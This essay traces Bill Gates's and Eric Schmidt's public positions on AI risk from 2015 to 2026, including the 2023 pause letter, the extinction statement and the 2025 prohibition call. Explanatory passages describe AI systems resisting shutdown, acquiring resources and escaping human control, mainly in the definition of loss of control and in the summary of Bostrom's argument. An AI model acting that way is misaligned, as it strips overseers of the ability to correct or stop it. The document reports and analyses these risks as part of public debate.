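# Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt on whether AI risk can be managed, 2015 to 2026

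## The two men, their former offices and the terms of the debate

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and ran it for 25 years, and Eric Schmidt ran Google for a decade. Both companies are now central to the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. Both men have warned the public for years that AI is dangerous, but neither has concluded that development should stop. When an open letter in the spring of 2023 called for laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months, both rejected the idea.

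Their views have changed in different ways since 2015. Gates was worried at first, argued in July 2023 that the risks were "real but manageable", and by September 2026 was calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near", as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *'A billion deaths'*. Schmidt at first dismissed the worry. He later proposed conditions for switching AI systems off, and then a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. Yet in late 2026 he complained that the industry "does a terrible job of marketing our benefits", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*.

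Both men oppose stopping AI development, but Gates's opposition is qualified. In an August 2026 essay, he wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he did not expect to see one, according to Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI*. The two men agree that the technology is dangerous, and neither has called for a halt, yet they sound less and less alike. Their careers are less similar than they look, and "manageable" can mean more than one thing.

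### Offices and dates

Gates gave up power at Microsoft in stages. He was chief executive until 2000 (Associated Press, *Bill Gates says he is stepping down from Microsoft board*, ABC7 New York, 2020). He left day-to-day work on 27 June 2008, gave up the chairmanship on 4 February 2014 and announced his departure from the board on 13 March 2020 (Microsoft, 2020). He stayed on as technology adviser to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and still holds that post.

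Since 2008 Gates has worked mainly on the Gates Foundation, which he and Melinda French Gates launched in 2000 and which he has chaired alone since she left in 2024. It spent about $8 billion in 2025 on health, education and poverty. That work led him to a famous warning in March 2015, when he told a TED audience in Vancouver that if anything killed more than ten million people in the coming decades, it would more likely be a virus than a war. Covid-19 appeared in China less than five years later. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bill Gates prévient que l'IA entraînera 20 ans de bouleversements* (2026) mentions the talk in its report on his warnings about AI, and he now regularly cites an engineered disease as an example of what AI could make easier.

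Schmidt was Google's chief executive from July 2001 to April 2011 and its executive chairman from then until January 2018. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2019), gave these dates when it announced that he would leave its board on 19 June 2019. He too became a technical adviser, on a salary of one dollar a year. That arrangement ended in February 2020, according to *Eric Schmidt, Who Led Google to Dominance, Has Left Company*, a CNET story carried by CBS News. The story is based on one unnamed source, and neither Schmidt nor Google would comment.

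By then Schmidt had a second career advising the government. From 2016 to 2020 he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which brings new technology to the Pentagon's attention, and until 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress. Both appointments overlapped with his work as an adviser to Google, and CBS News mentioned critics who feared he would push the company's interests. He founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture, in 2017, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation concerned with America's technological rivalry with China, in 2021. He invests in start-ups that develop military technology, and since March 2025 he has also been chief executive of the rocket maker Relativity Space.

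Neither man ran Microsoft or Google after 2015. But Schmidt remained executive chairman for more than two years after that year ended, and in March 2016 he spoke in Seoul at the press conference before Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. He began dismissing the danger while he held office, which would fit the idea that people feel freer to voice worries after leaving a company. That explanation fits Gates badly, because he voiced concern in 2015 while sitting on Microsoft's board, and his alarm grew most between 2023 and 2026, when his position at the company did not change. Both men's financial interests also complicate the explanation. Schmidt still held about $5.3 billion of company stock when he left, and Gates remains an active technology investor, though he says the profits go to his foundation.

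### Five terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. A single system that could keep a firm's accounts, write its software and draft its contracts about as well as the people it pays to do so would be a step towards AGI. One that could also do nearly every other office job that well would qualify. Definitions vary widely, so a forecast of AGI within five years means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

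*Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes it more plainly as AIs able to do "approximately all of the things better than you". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, imagined an extreme example in a November 2026 post, reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*: a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". AGI would be enough to upset the labour market, but the fear that humanity will lose its place to machines is mostly a fear of superintelligence.

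*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. For example, a model might design and train its successor, which would then design and train the next one in less time. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic reserves the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds, "We are not there yet."

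However, machines can take over much of the research before that point. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated late in 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. According to thezvi, people still supplied the better ideas about what to try. "AI is improving itself" can describe research that people direct or research that involves no people at all. The physics professor who spoke of "the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) was talking about full autonomy.

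*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, for example because it prevents engineers from shutting it down. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi observed that some people use such language as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something milder, a gradual loss of human influence. The idea is still definite enough for evaluators to work with. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned regular assessments of loss-of-control risk for individual companies. Anthropic accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk.

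Schmidt's best-known remedy is to "unplug it". Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026) retold the exchange in which he gave that answer to a question about systems so advanced that people no longer understand what they are doing. People can lose their understanding of a system well before they lose the ability to stop it. His remedy applies only in that interval, because losing control means no longer being able to unplug the system.

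*Misuse* is harm done by people who deliberately use AI for fraud, cyberattacks, weapons or terrorism. In an August 2026 interview with GeekWire, Gates gave the example of someone using a model that designs molecules to engineer a new disease. Because the machine is doing what its user wants, misuse needs different remedies from loss of control. A developer's off-switch cannot stop a copy running on a terrorist's own computer, which is why Gates, in Business Today's *'AI could unleash 20 years of disruption'*, singled out models whose safeguards people can remove. A government that policed every user perfectly could still face a system that will not obey anyone.

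### Three questions, and two meanings of "manageable"

Public debate about AI conflates how bad the worst outcome could be, how likely it is, and whether institutions can prevent it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Bill Gates*, Gates told NBC News in September 2026 that AI was powerful enough to cause events that kill a billion people, but that wiping out humanity would be very hard. This describes the possible scale of a disaster without estimating its probability. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that he went further on the *Decoder* podcast in October, saying that AI made nuclear weapons look like nothing, though he denied being a doomer in the same conversation. These statements are consistent, because someone can think a technology capable of unprecedented harm without thinking that the harm will probably come.

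Other people do give odds. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts it at one in three within ten years, according to a tabloid report, RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). These figures are personal judgements, not measurements, and they cannot be compared with Gates's billion deaths because they concern a different event.

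Expected harm is severity multiplied by likelihood. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an event that kills a billion people has an expected toll of ten million, the same number Gates used in his pandemic talk. So a person can think a disaster is unlikely and still rank preventing it above almost everything else a government does.

There are three main positions on AI risk. The first is dismissal, the view that the likelihood of catastrophe is near zero, so there is little to prevent. President Trump gave a clear example when he answered predictions that the technology will kill people by saying it "won't happen", according to RadarOnline. The second, the manageable-risk view, is that the dangers are serious but laws, institutions and technical work can contain them without halting development. The third is that catastrophe is the likely result.

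That last view usually comes with a condition. thezvi argues that no existing plan would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. The same writer thinks it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future during that year, in part because superintelligence may well take longer. He could agree with a defender of the manageable-risk view about how bad things might get and about the need for new laws. They would disagree over whether any law that lets development continue at its present speed could be enough. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction falls between the two views, since it makes extinction unlikely but is too high for the risk to be comfortably called contained.

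The word "manageable" can be a forecast that we will manage, or a conditional claim that we could manage if particular people did particular things. A doctor who tells a patient that diabetes is manageable normally means the conditional, and a patient who takes it as a forecast may skip the insulin.

If governments do nothing for three years, the forecast looks less likely to come true, but the conditional could still be true. To refute the conditional, a critic has to show that the proposed measures would fail even if everyone adopted them, for instance because nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence obedient. Wang's post is a clear example of the conditional. He wrote that he strongly believed a good future was possible, but that it probably required the whole industry to leave what he called the "default path".

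It is easier to claim that AI risk can be managed if certain conditions are met than to claim it outright. Sometimes it is too easy, because almost any danger is manageable given enough cooperation. The conditional claim is informative only when the speaker names who must act and what they must do. Gates did this for one case in his GeekWire interview. He said governments should require monitoring of every AI model able to design new molecules, including free models, under rules that stop a company from copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. Such a rule might not hold for a model that anybody can download, but the proposal is specific enough for critics to test.

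In July 2023 Gates called the risks of AI "real but manageable", which leaned towards a forecast that they would be managed. That was his view at the time. By October 2026 he was speaking conditionally and not very hopefully. In the interview that Business Today reported, he said he was "very concerned that the bad stuff will not be minimized" and expected many of the benefits to come slowly "if we don't manage it the right way". Schmidt's remedy, pulling the plug, has always been conditional, since it protects people only if somebody is watching the machine and is willing to unplug it in time.

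## 2015 to 2022: Gates voices concern and Schmidt dismisses it

In May 2013 a young member of a television audience asked Gates whether artificial intelligence would ever surpass the human mind. Gates thought machines would need a very long time to match human judgement. He called the problem solvable and said that humanity had to deal with climate change first. According to Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, a catalogue of his remarks, he also said it would take at least five times as long as the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029. Taken literally, which Gates may not have intended, his estimate meant the 2090s or later.

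### The Reddit answer of January 2015

Gates sounded more worried twenty months later, when he took questions from Reddit users on 28 January 2015. One asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting everything people do online could protect them from it. Gates replied, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He ignored the part about encryption, as Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* pointed out.

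He then described two stages. In the first, machines that are not superintelligent do many jobs, which "should be positive if we manage it well". In the second, a few decades later, machines are intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Elon Musk "and some others", and didn't understand why some people were not concerned. GeekWire printed the five-sentence answer in full.

Gates used the word "manage" only about the first stage. He thought that people could make automation turn out well, but he gave no such assurance about superintelligence, not even a conditional one. He also did not estimate the odds of disaster or take up the questioner's word "existential". He did predict that machines would take over jobs first and that the danger would follow decades later. A government that accepted this order could treat superintelligence as the next generation's problem and use the first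 stage to prepare for the second.

Headline writers overstated his answer. Quartz said Gates found AI "scary", and The Week had him calling it "a threat to humans", but he wrote neither phrase. In the same session he looked forward to computers that would be very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years, and to robots that could pick fruit or move a hospital patient. Despite his concern about superintelligence, he was also helping to build AI products, and mentioned his work at Microsoft on a "Personal Agent", software meant to remember everything for its users and help them find it again.

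### Microsoft's researchers disagree

A few days before Gates spoke, Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory, took nearly the opposite view. In a video marking a prize for his work on AI, he acknowledged that some people feared humanity would lose control of certain kinds of intelligence, but said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* contrasted his view with the warnings of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

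The BBC's headline also overstated Horvitz's position at Microsoft. The Guardian corrected a similar mistake on 29 January, according to News Sniffer (2015), an archive of changes to news stories. Horvitz ran the laboratory in Redmond, while Peter Lee was head of Microsoft Research.

Horvitz was confident because he expected people to be "very proactive" about how they put AI systems to use. Another part of his remarks gives some reason to doubt that forecast. He expected AI to be the next, and perhaps the last, enduring battleground among the big technology companies, and said that over a quarter of his laboratory's attention and resources went into it. If he was right about the competition, companies would have an incentive to release products before they had finished checking them, and he needed a further reason to expect them to be careful.

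He conceded one danger, to privacy, because AI systems would be able to infer more and more about their users from scattered data. But he thought AI could also help protect privacy. A service might work out exactly which information it needed and promise each user that the chance of anyone ever looking at a given query was one in 10,000.

### What Gates argued at Boao

Gates explained his reasoning more fully on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum in China, where Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewed him and Musk together. China Daily (2015) printed a scrambled version of Gates's argument that day and attributed it to Musk. 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) quotes Gates at greater length and more clearly.

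Gates said that evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, a procedure that turns experience into knowledge, but that it runs on poor hardware. The brain is slow and has little memory, it can send data to other brains only by talking, and every new person has to start from nothing. Nobody had yet written such an algorithm in software. Once somebody did, Gates argued, the machine would have none of these limits and would be "at the superhuman level almost as soon as that algorithm is implanted in silicon". Its makers might not even notice when it passed the human level. It could also read everything people had put on the internet.

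This fits his Reddit answer, but it makes the later stage look more dangerous, because there might be decades before anyone found the algorithm and almost no time afterwards. The danger depends largely on Gates's assumption that the algorithm would arrive all at once. In that case, the first machine that needs controlling may already be cleverer than the people trying to control it. If researchers instead find the algorithm in pieces over many years, they can study a series of partly capable machines and correct their mistakes as they go.

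Musk compared AI with nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy and containing it safely is hard, and concluded that far more effort should go into safety than into making AI more capable. Gates said he took the risk just as seriously, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), a note from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. He also endorsed safety research as a remedy, praising a new programme on beneficial AI to which Musk had pledged $10 million. In *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, Tegmark (2015) thanked Gates on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which ran the programme, for calling it "absolutely fantastic".

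### The book he recommended

At Boao, Gates also said he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that a machine capable of recursive self-improvement might soon far surpass human abilities, an event he calls an intelligence explosion. Greater intelligence would not necessarily give the machine humane goals, because a system can be extremely good at pursuing a goal that nobody should want. Whatever its goal, the machine would have reason to acquire resources, which would probably help it succeed, and to prevent anyone from switching it off, which would make it fail. If it was also far more capable than people, they might be unable to correct it, so they would have to get its goals right beforehand, possibly at the first attempt.

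Bostrom's argument is famously gloomy, but it is conditional. He compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose survival now depends on humans, a cleverer primate. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) summarises his book as arguing that people risk engineering their own extinction if they do not manage the development of AI carefully.

Bostrom opens with some economic history to make a sudden jump seem less outlandish. He cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy took 224,000 years to double in the hunter-gatherer age, 909 years in the farming age and 6.3 years in the industrial age. Another transition of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Two transitions are a weak basis for predicting a third, but if Hanson's figures are roughly right, growth has already sped up more than a hundredfold twice, and the people alive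 before each transition would have found that hard to believe.

Khatchadourian found that people who dismissed the problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex". Another researcher said he worried about it no more than about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, who worked at Microsoft, thought the whole argument was really about religion. The sceptics could point out that AI systems of the time could barely guide a robot to open a door.

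Gates had no patience with this, asking at Boao, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" He agreed with the sceptics that superintelligence was a long way off, but he thought a danger several decades away already deserved attention. The robot's trouble with the door is irrelevant to that view. The better objection was that nobody in 2015 knew what a superintelligent machine would look like, so early safety research might turn out to be useless.

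### Gates from 2016 to 2018

Gates repeated his view in 2016 but did little to develop it. At the World Economic Forum that January, he said that an AI might not share human goals, and that this risk was worth watching but not yet pressing. Hutt (2016), in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, reported that he sided with Musk and Hawking again in another Reddit session that March. When a user asked about regulating AI, Gates said he had not seen a concrete proposal but thought the subject worth discussing, because a few people in control of an extremely intelligent system would have dangerous power, and controlling the system might eventually become a problem. Afflictor's *Has There Been A Problem Or Challenge That's Made You* collected answers from the session.

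In June 2016 Gates recommended Bostrom's book again, this time at the Code Conference, a gathering of technology executives. In the same remarks he called AI "the most exciting thing going on", according to the World Economic Forum's website. By January 2018 he was describing AI as "simply better software" and talking mainly about factories and jobs. Emerj found far fewer verifiable remarks on the subject from him than from Musk, and no in-depth discussion. He had expressed his early concern only in a few short answers and book recommendations.

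### Schmidt's reasons for optimism

Schmidt was much more optimistic than Gates. In Seoul in March 2016, he accepted that AI would displace workers but saw its evolution as natural (Meyer, 2016, *Google's Schmidt Sees AI Evolution As 'Natural' Despite Job Displacement*). Two weeks later, at Columbia University in New York, he said that computers running amok belonged in films (Roberts, 2016, *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*).

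Schmidt gave his reasons at length on 28 June 2016, in a Fortune article written with Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars. *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016) began by comparing those cars with human drivers, who learn mostly from their own mistakes. When one self-driving car makes an error, the whole fleet learns from it, and each new car starts with everything the earlier ones learned. Gates had made almost the same observation at Boao when he complained that every new human starts from nothing, but he had found it alarming. Machines that share their lessons can outpace people at other things besides driving safely, and a flaw in shared software reaches every car at once.

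They then cited past fears that the Kodak camera would destroy art and that electricity was too dangerous to use. Those fears faded once millions of people had the technology and its makers had developed it openly. The examples may be too selective, since we can learn little from two fears that faded about the ones that did not. Electricity really was dangerous, and it became safer partly because engineers and governments imposed wiring standards, so its history supports managing a danger at least as much as it supports relaxing about it.

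The two men were less dismissive of "doomsday scenarios" than their title suggested. They thought such scenarios deserved "thoughtful consideration", but said that the AI of the day succeeded only at narrow, repetitive tasks for which it had many examples. They added that no researcher wanted to live in a science-fiction dystopia. Google and other companies were already studying how to ensure that people could interrupt AI systems whenever necessary, and how to protect them from cyberattack. Google had also made its TensorFlow software free for anyone to inspect and improve.

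Schmidt and Thrun's most substantial point was the research on interruption, because it addressed loss of control directly. Their other points did not address Gates and Bostrom's argument, which concerned future machines and so was not answered by the limits of those of 2016. Bostrom's argument also applies to well-meaning engineers, because they could specify the wrong goal. Schmidt and Thrun concluded that their "excitement for the endless possibilities" far outweighed the long-term concerns, but excitement is a poor measure of how likely those concerns are to come true.

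On 25 May 2018, the advertising executive Maurice Lévy interviewed Schmidt at the VivaTech conference in Paris. Asked about Musk's warnings, Schmidt replied, "I think Elon is exactly wrong." According to TechCrunch, he said Musk did not understand how the technology would make every human being smarter. Schmidt then asked whether anyone would have declined to invent the telephone because evil people might misuse it. He said the sensible course was to build it and find a way to police the misuse. International Business Times also reported that he shared Musk's concern about misuse.

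The telephone analogy works for misuse by fraudsters and terrorists. But Musk and Gates also feared systems that escape human control, which a telephone cannot do. Schmidt was still on Alphabet's board at the time (9to5Google, *Talking Schmidt*, 2018), so his remark cannot show whether leaving office changed his view.

### Schmidt turns to China

Schmidt worried more about rivalry between states. In September 2018, in Conversations with Tyler's *Eric Schmidt on the Life-Changing Magic of Systematizing, Scaling, and Saying "Thanks"*, he discussed the possibility that the internet would split in two, one half led by China and the other by America. A month earlier, Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Schmidt would chair it, and Horvitz would be one of its fifteen members.

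The commission published its final report in March 2021 and warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and American chip-making to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. The commissioners feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance, and expected states to use AI weapons early in future conflicts. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted anyone could verify it. But they wanted America to affirm that only a human could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Their main remedy for the dangers of AI was for America to stay ahead, which would be hard to do while slowing down.

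Later that year Schmidt published *The Age of AI* with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT. They were more worried about the effects of competition itself. They argued that AI could be both destructive and easy to copy, unlike nuclear weapons, which require large installations that governments can watch, or rifles, which spread easily but cannot destroy a country. AI would also have countless civilian uses, so the methods of nuclear arms control would not transfer neatly. Inspectors who can count missiles cannot easily tell what a piece of software can do. The three therefore urged rival powers, above all America and China, to talk regularly about the limits they would accept and to give leaders more time to decide in a crisis.

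In July 2022 Schmidt took the comparison further at the Aspen Security Forum. He recalled how the nuclear powers had gradually agreed on rules about weapons tests to avoid alarming one another, and complained that nobody was working on an equivalent for AI.

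## Spring 2023: a pause rejected and an extinction warning signed

Gates had been meeting OpenAI's staff since 2016. In mid-2022 he challenged them to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high school students take for university credit, without preparing it for the specific questions. He chose biology because the exam tests critical thinking as well as recall, and he expected the work to take two or three years.

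OpenAI needed only a few months. In September Gates watched its GPT model answer 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and write answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the model the highest possible score. The group then asked it what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its reply was probably better than most people in the room could have given. Only one other demonstration had struck him as equally revolutionary. In 1980, a programmer showed him the kind of graphical interface that later became Windows.

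Gates told this story on 21 March 2023 in *The Age of AI has Begun*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. That day, Prakash (2023), in *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'*, described him as "famously optimistic" about the technology. Eight years earlier, Gates had counted himself among those who were concerned.

Gates still raised the concern in a few paragraphs near the end. He first discussed misuse, the threat from "humans armed with AI", and said governments should work with companies to limit it. He then asked whether a machine might decide that humans are a threat or stop caring about them. He answered "Possibly," but said the problem was "no more urgent today than it was before the AI developments" of the previous few months.

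Gates's reasoning had hardly changed since Boao. He still tied the risk to the invention of a general learning algorithm, which he thought could be "a decade away or a century away". A machine that ran one would probably be able to set its own goals, which might conflict with ours. He asked whether people should try to prevent anyone from ever building such a machine, but left the question open and said it would become more pressing with time. He argued that the recent breakthroughs had not brought such a machine substantially closer, because AI still did not control the physical world and could not choose its own goals.

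This was consistent with what he had said in 2015, since a problem can be serious without having become more urgent. But the biology exam fits poorly with his conclusion. He had just watched OpenAI do in months what he expected to take years, so he had reason to expect later advances sooner too. In the same essay, he predicted that developers would largely fix the models' invented facts and poor mathematics in under two years. His point about goals also does not refute Bostrom's argument, because a machine can do great damage pursuing a goal its makers chose badly. Gates again recommended Bostrom's book, along with two others, and said the three authors disagreed with each other.

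### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, the day after Gates's essay and about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would have covered only training, so the laboratories could have kept selling GPT-4 and earlier models. The signatories wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety rules, and they wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies did not stop quickly.

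More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023). They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Pranksters had added some false names before the launch. The Future of Life Institute admitted this two days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), where it also said that not every signatory agreed with the letter completely.

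Gates told Reuters soon afterwards that a pause would not solve the challenges and would be hard to apply globally. The first objection is true but weak, because the letter's supporters did not think six months of inactivity would make AI safe. They wanted time, and its value would have depended on how people used it. Gates could have answered that safety researchers learn most from the newest models and would have had less to study during a pause, but in March 2023 the newest model was a week old and nobody had come close to understanding it.

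The difficulty of applying a pause worldwide is a better objection. The letter was addressed to all AI laboratories, and one that doubts its rivals will stop has a strong reason to continue. The letter's defenders could reply that very few companies had the chips and money to train anything beyond GPT-4 that spring, so a pause needed the agreement of only a handful of firms, most of them American. The Future of Life Institute also pointed out that society had "hit pause on other technologies" that might prove catastrophic, such as human cloning. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI promises profits and military advantages that human cloning does not. A government asked to give up AI development for six months would want to know what everyone else was doing.

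Gates objected more to the feasibility of a pause than to the idea of slowing down, which fits his 2026 statement that he would likely support a credible worldwide plan.

Schmidt opposed the pause because he thought it would benefit China. This fits his work on the national security commission, which mainly proposed to deal with AI's dangers by keeping America ahead. Whether he was right depends partly on how far ahead America was. If Chinese laboratories were more than six months behind, a pause would have shortened the American lead without ending it. Those laboratories also learned a great deal from what American companies published and released, so a pause might have slowed them too, though surely by less.

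His argument has two deeper problems. It applies equally to a pause of any length in any year, as long as China has not agreed to one, so it doesn't help determine when the danger would be great enough to justify stopping. It also assumes that the benefit to China is a loss to America, which is true for weapons and commerce but not obviously for loss of control. A country gains little by building a superintelligence first if nobody knows how to control it.

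The letter's defenders could also have cited Schmidt's own earlier statements. In 2021 he and his co-authors had urged America and China to discuss limits on AI, and in 2022 he complained that nobody was working on an equivalent of the nuclear test rules. His objection to pausing alone was a reason to seek a pause that China would join. Schmidt could fairly answer that negotiating such a deal would take far longer than six months, and that the letter had asked laboratories to stop immediately.

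Nobody found out who was right, because the pause never took place. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* recalled two years later that the letter had eventually gathered more than 33,000 signatures and that the laboratories had ignored it. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Twenty-two words about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published the one-sentence extinction statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

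Gates signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. His name is eighth on the list, and his affiliation is given as Gates Ventures, his private office, rather than Microsoft. Three of the seven people above him ran leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories from these companies included OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei; and Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and co-founder Shane Legg.

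Microsoft's signatories included Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, by then its chief scientific officer. In 2015, Horvitz had said that he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of AI. He may have changed his mind, or he may still have thought such a loss unlikely but worth attention.

Schmidt is not among the hundreds of signatories the Center displayed in October 2024, and neither are Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, the chief executives of Microsoft and Google. The list does not show whether anyone asked them to sign or whether they refused.

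### What Gates put his name to

The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but not on how large the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could honestly sign, and so could Hinton, who is listed first and whose estimate is at least a hundred times higher. Gates's signature is therefore poor evidence of how likely he thought extinction was.

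The sentence proposes no policy either. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted it short because he thought longer statements lose their core message and "people might object to small details". He hoped it would inspire further thought about policies, according to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. The Center also hoped, according to its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that the sentence would widen the range of views people could respectably voice. Researchers who privately feared extinction would now know that many others did too, and that those others also knew the fear was shared.

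Gates could therefore sign the warning in May after rejecting a pause earlier that spring. Someone who considers preventing nuclear war a global priority may still oppose unilateral disarmament because they think it would make war more likely. Schmidt could also have signed without retracting what he had said about China. At the other extreme, the signatories included Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had objected to the pause letter because he thought six months was far too short.

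Gates's positions were consistent, but someone who calls a danger a global priority and rejects the first serious proposal for dealing with it ought to offer another. In March he had offered little beyond cooperation between governments and companies. His objection that a pause would be hard to apply globally also raises a problem for the statement he signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* included the claim that reducing the risk "will require global action", with as much effort as the world had put into preventing nuclear war. If worldwide cooperation is too hard for a six-month pause, it may be too hard for whatever would replace one. Gates needed a remedy that would either work without every country or give each country a better reason to take part.

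Six weeks after signing the extinction statement, Gates published an essay arguing that the risks of AI were manageable. Fortune (2023) reported that he was "dismissing fears the technology could destroy humanity", an odd description given that he had signed a warning about that risk.

### The complaint that it cost nothing

Meyer thought the statement appealed to people like Altman in large part because it lacked detail. In his view, it advertised how powerful their products were while "avoiding any concrete actions that could limit the A.I. leaders' future options". Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed a sentence with no technical content, which makes it hard to believe that nuance was his main concern.

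The complaint is mostly right about the executives. They gave up no money, delayed no product and accepted no rule. But a chief executive who has said publicly that his industry's product might cause human extinction will later find it harder to tell a legislator that the product needs no oversight, and his critics can quote him. The complaint fits Gates less closely, since he was not running a laboratory that a concrete promise would have constrained, though he did advise Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI.

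The linguist Emily Bender objected for a different reason. She thought the signatories were directing attention to the wrong danger, and she wanted people to worry about "the real harms" that companies were already doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Her objection would hold even if every signatory had promised to give something up. Meyer shared some of this worry and mentioned propaganda and bias. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who might have worried that AI would draw attention away from climate change, signed anyway. He told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

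### The call for a prohibition in October 2025

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025, calling for a narrower but much longer restriction. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported on the unusual alliance behind it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures. It still looks very much like a ban because it has no end date, although developers could end it by showing that they had met the conditions.

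*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement of its *Statement on Superintelligence*, names neither Gates nor Schmidt as a signatory. This is only weak evidence that they did not sign, because the announcement names just a few dozen people and the statement had 71,390 signatures by late July 2026.

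The evidence about the sitting executives is stronger. Gizmodo noticed that the institute had published comments from Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft AI, but that none of them had signed. All three had signed the 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction to be made a priority, but they did not endorse this policy for reducing it.

They had some reason to hesitate over the wording. The institute's announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, while the statement's website sets the threshold at *essentially all* of them. A company might build the first kind of system years before the second, and a regulator would have to know which one was illegal. On public support, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the institute's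 poll had found that 5% supported the unregulated status quo, and some of the other 95% may have had no opinion. More relevantly, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

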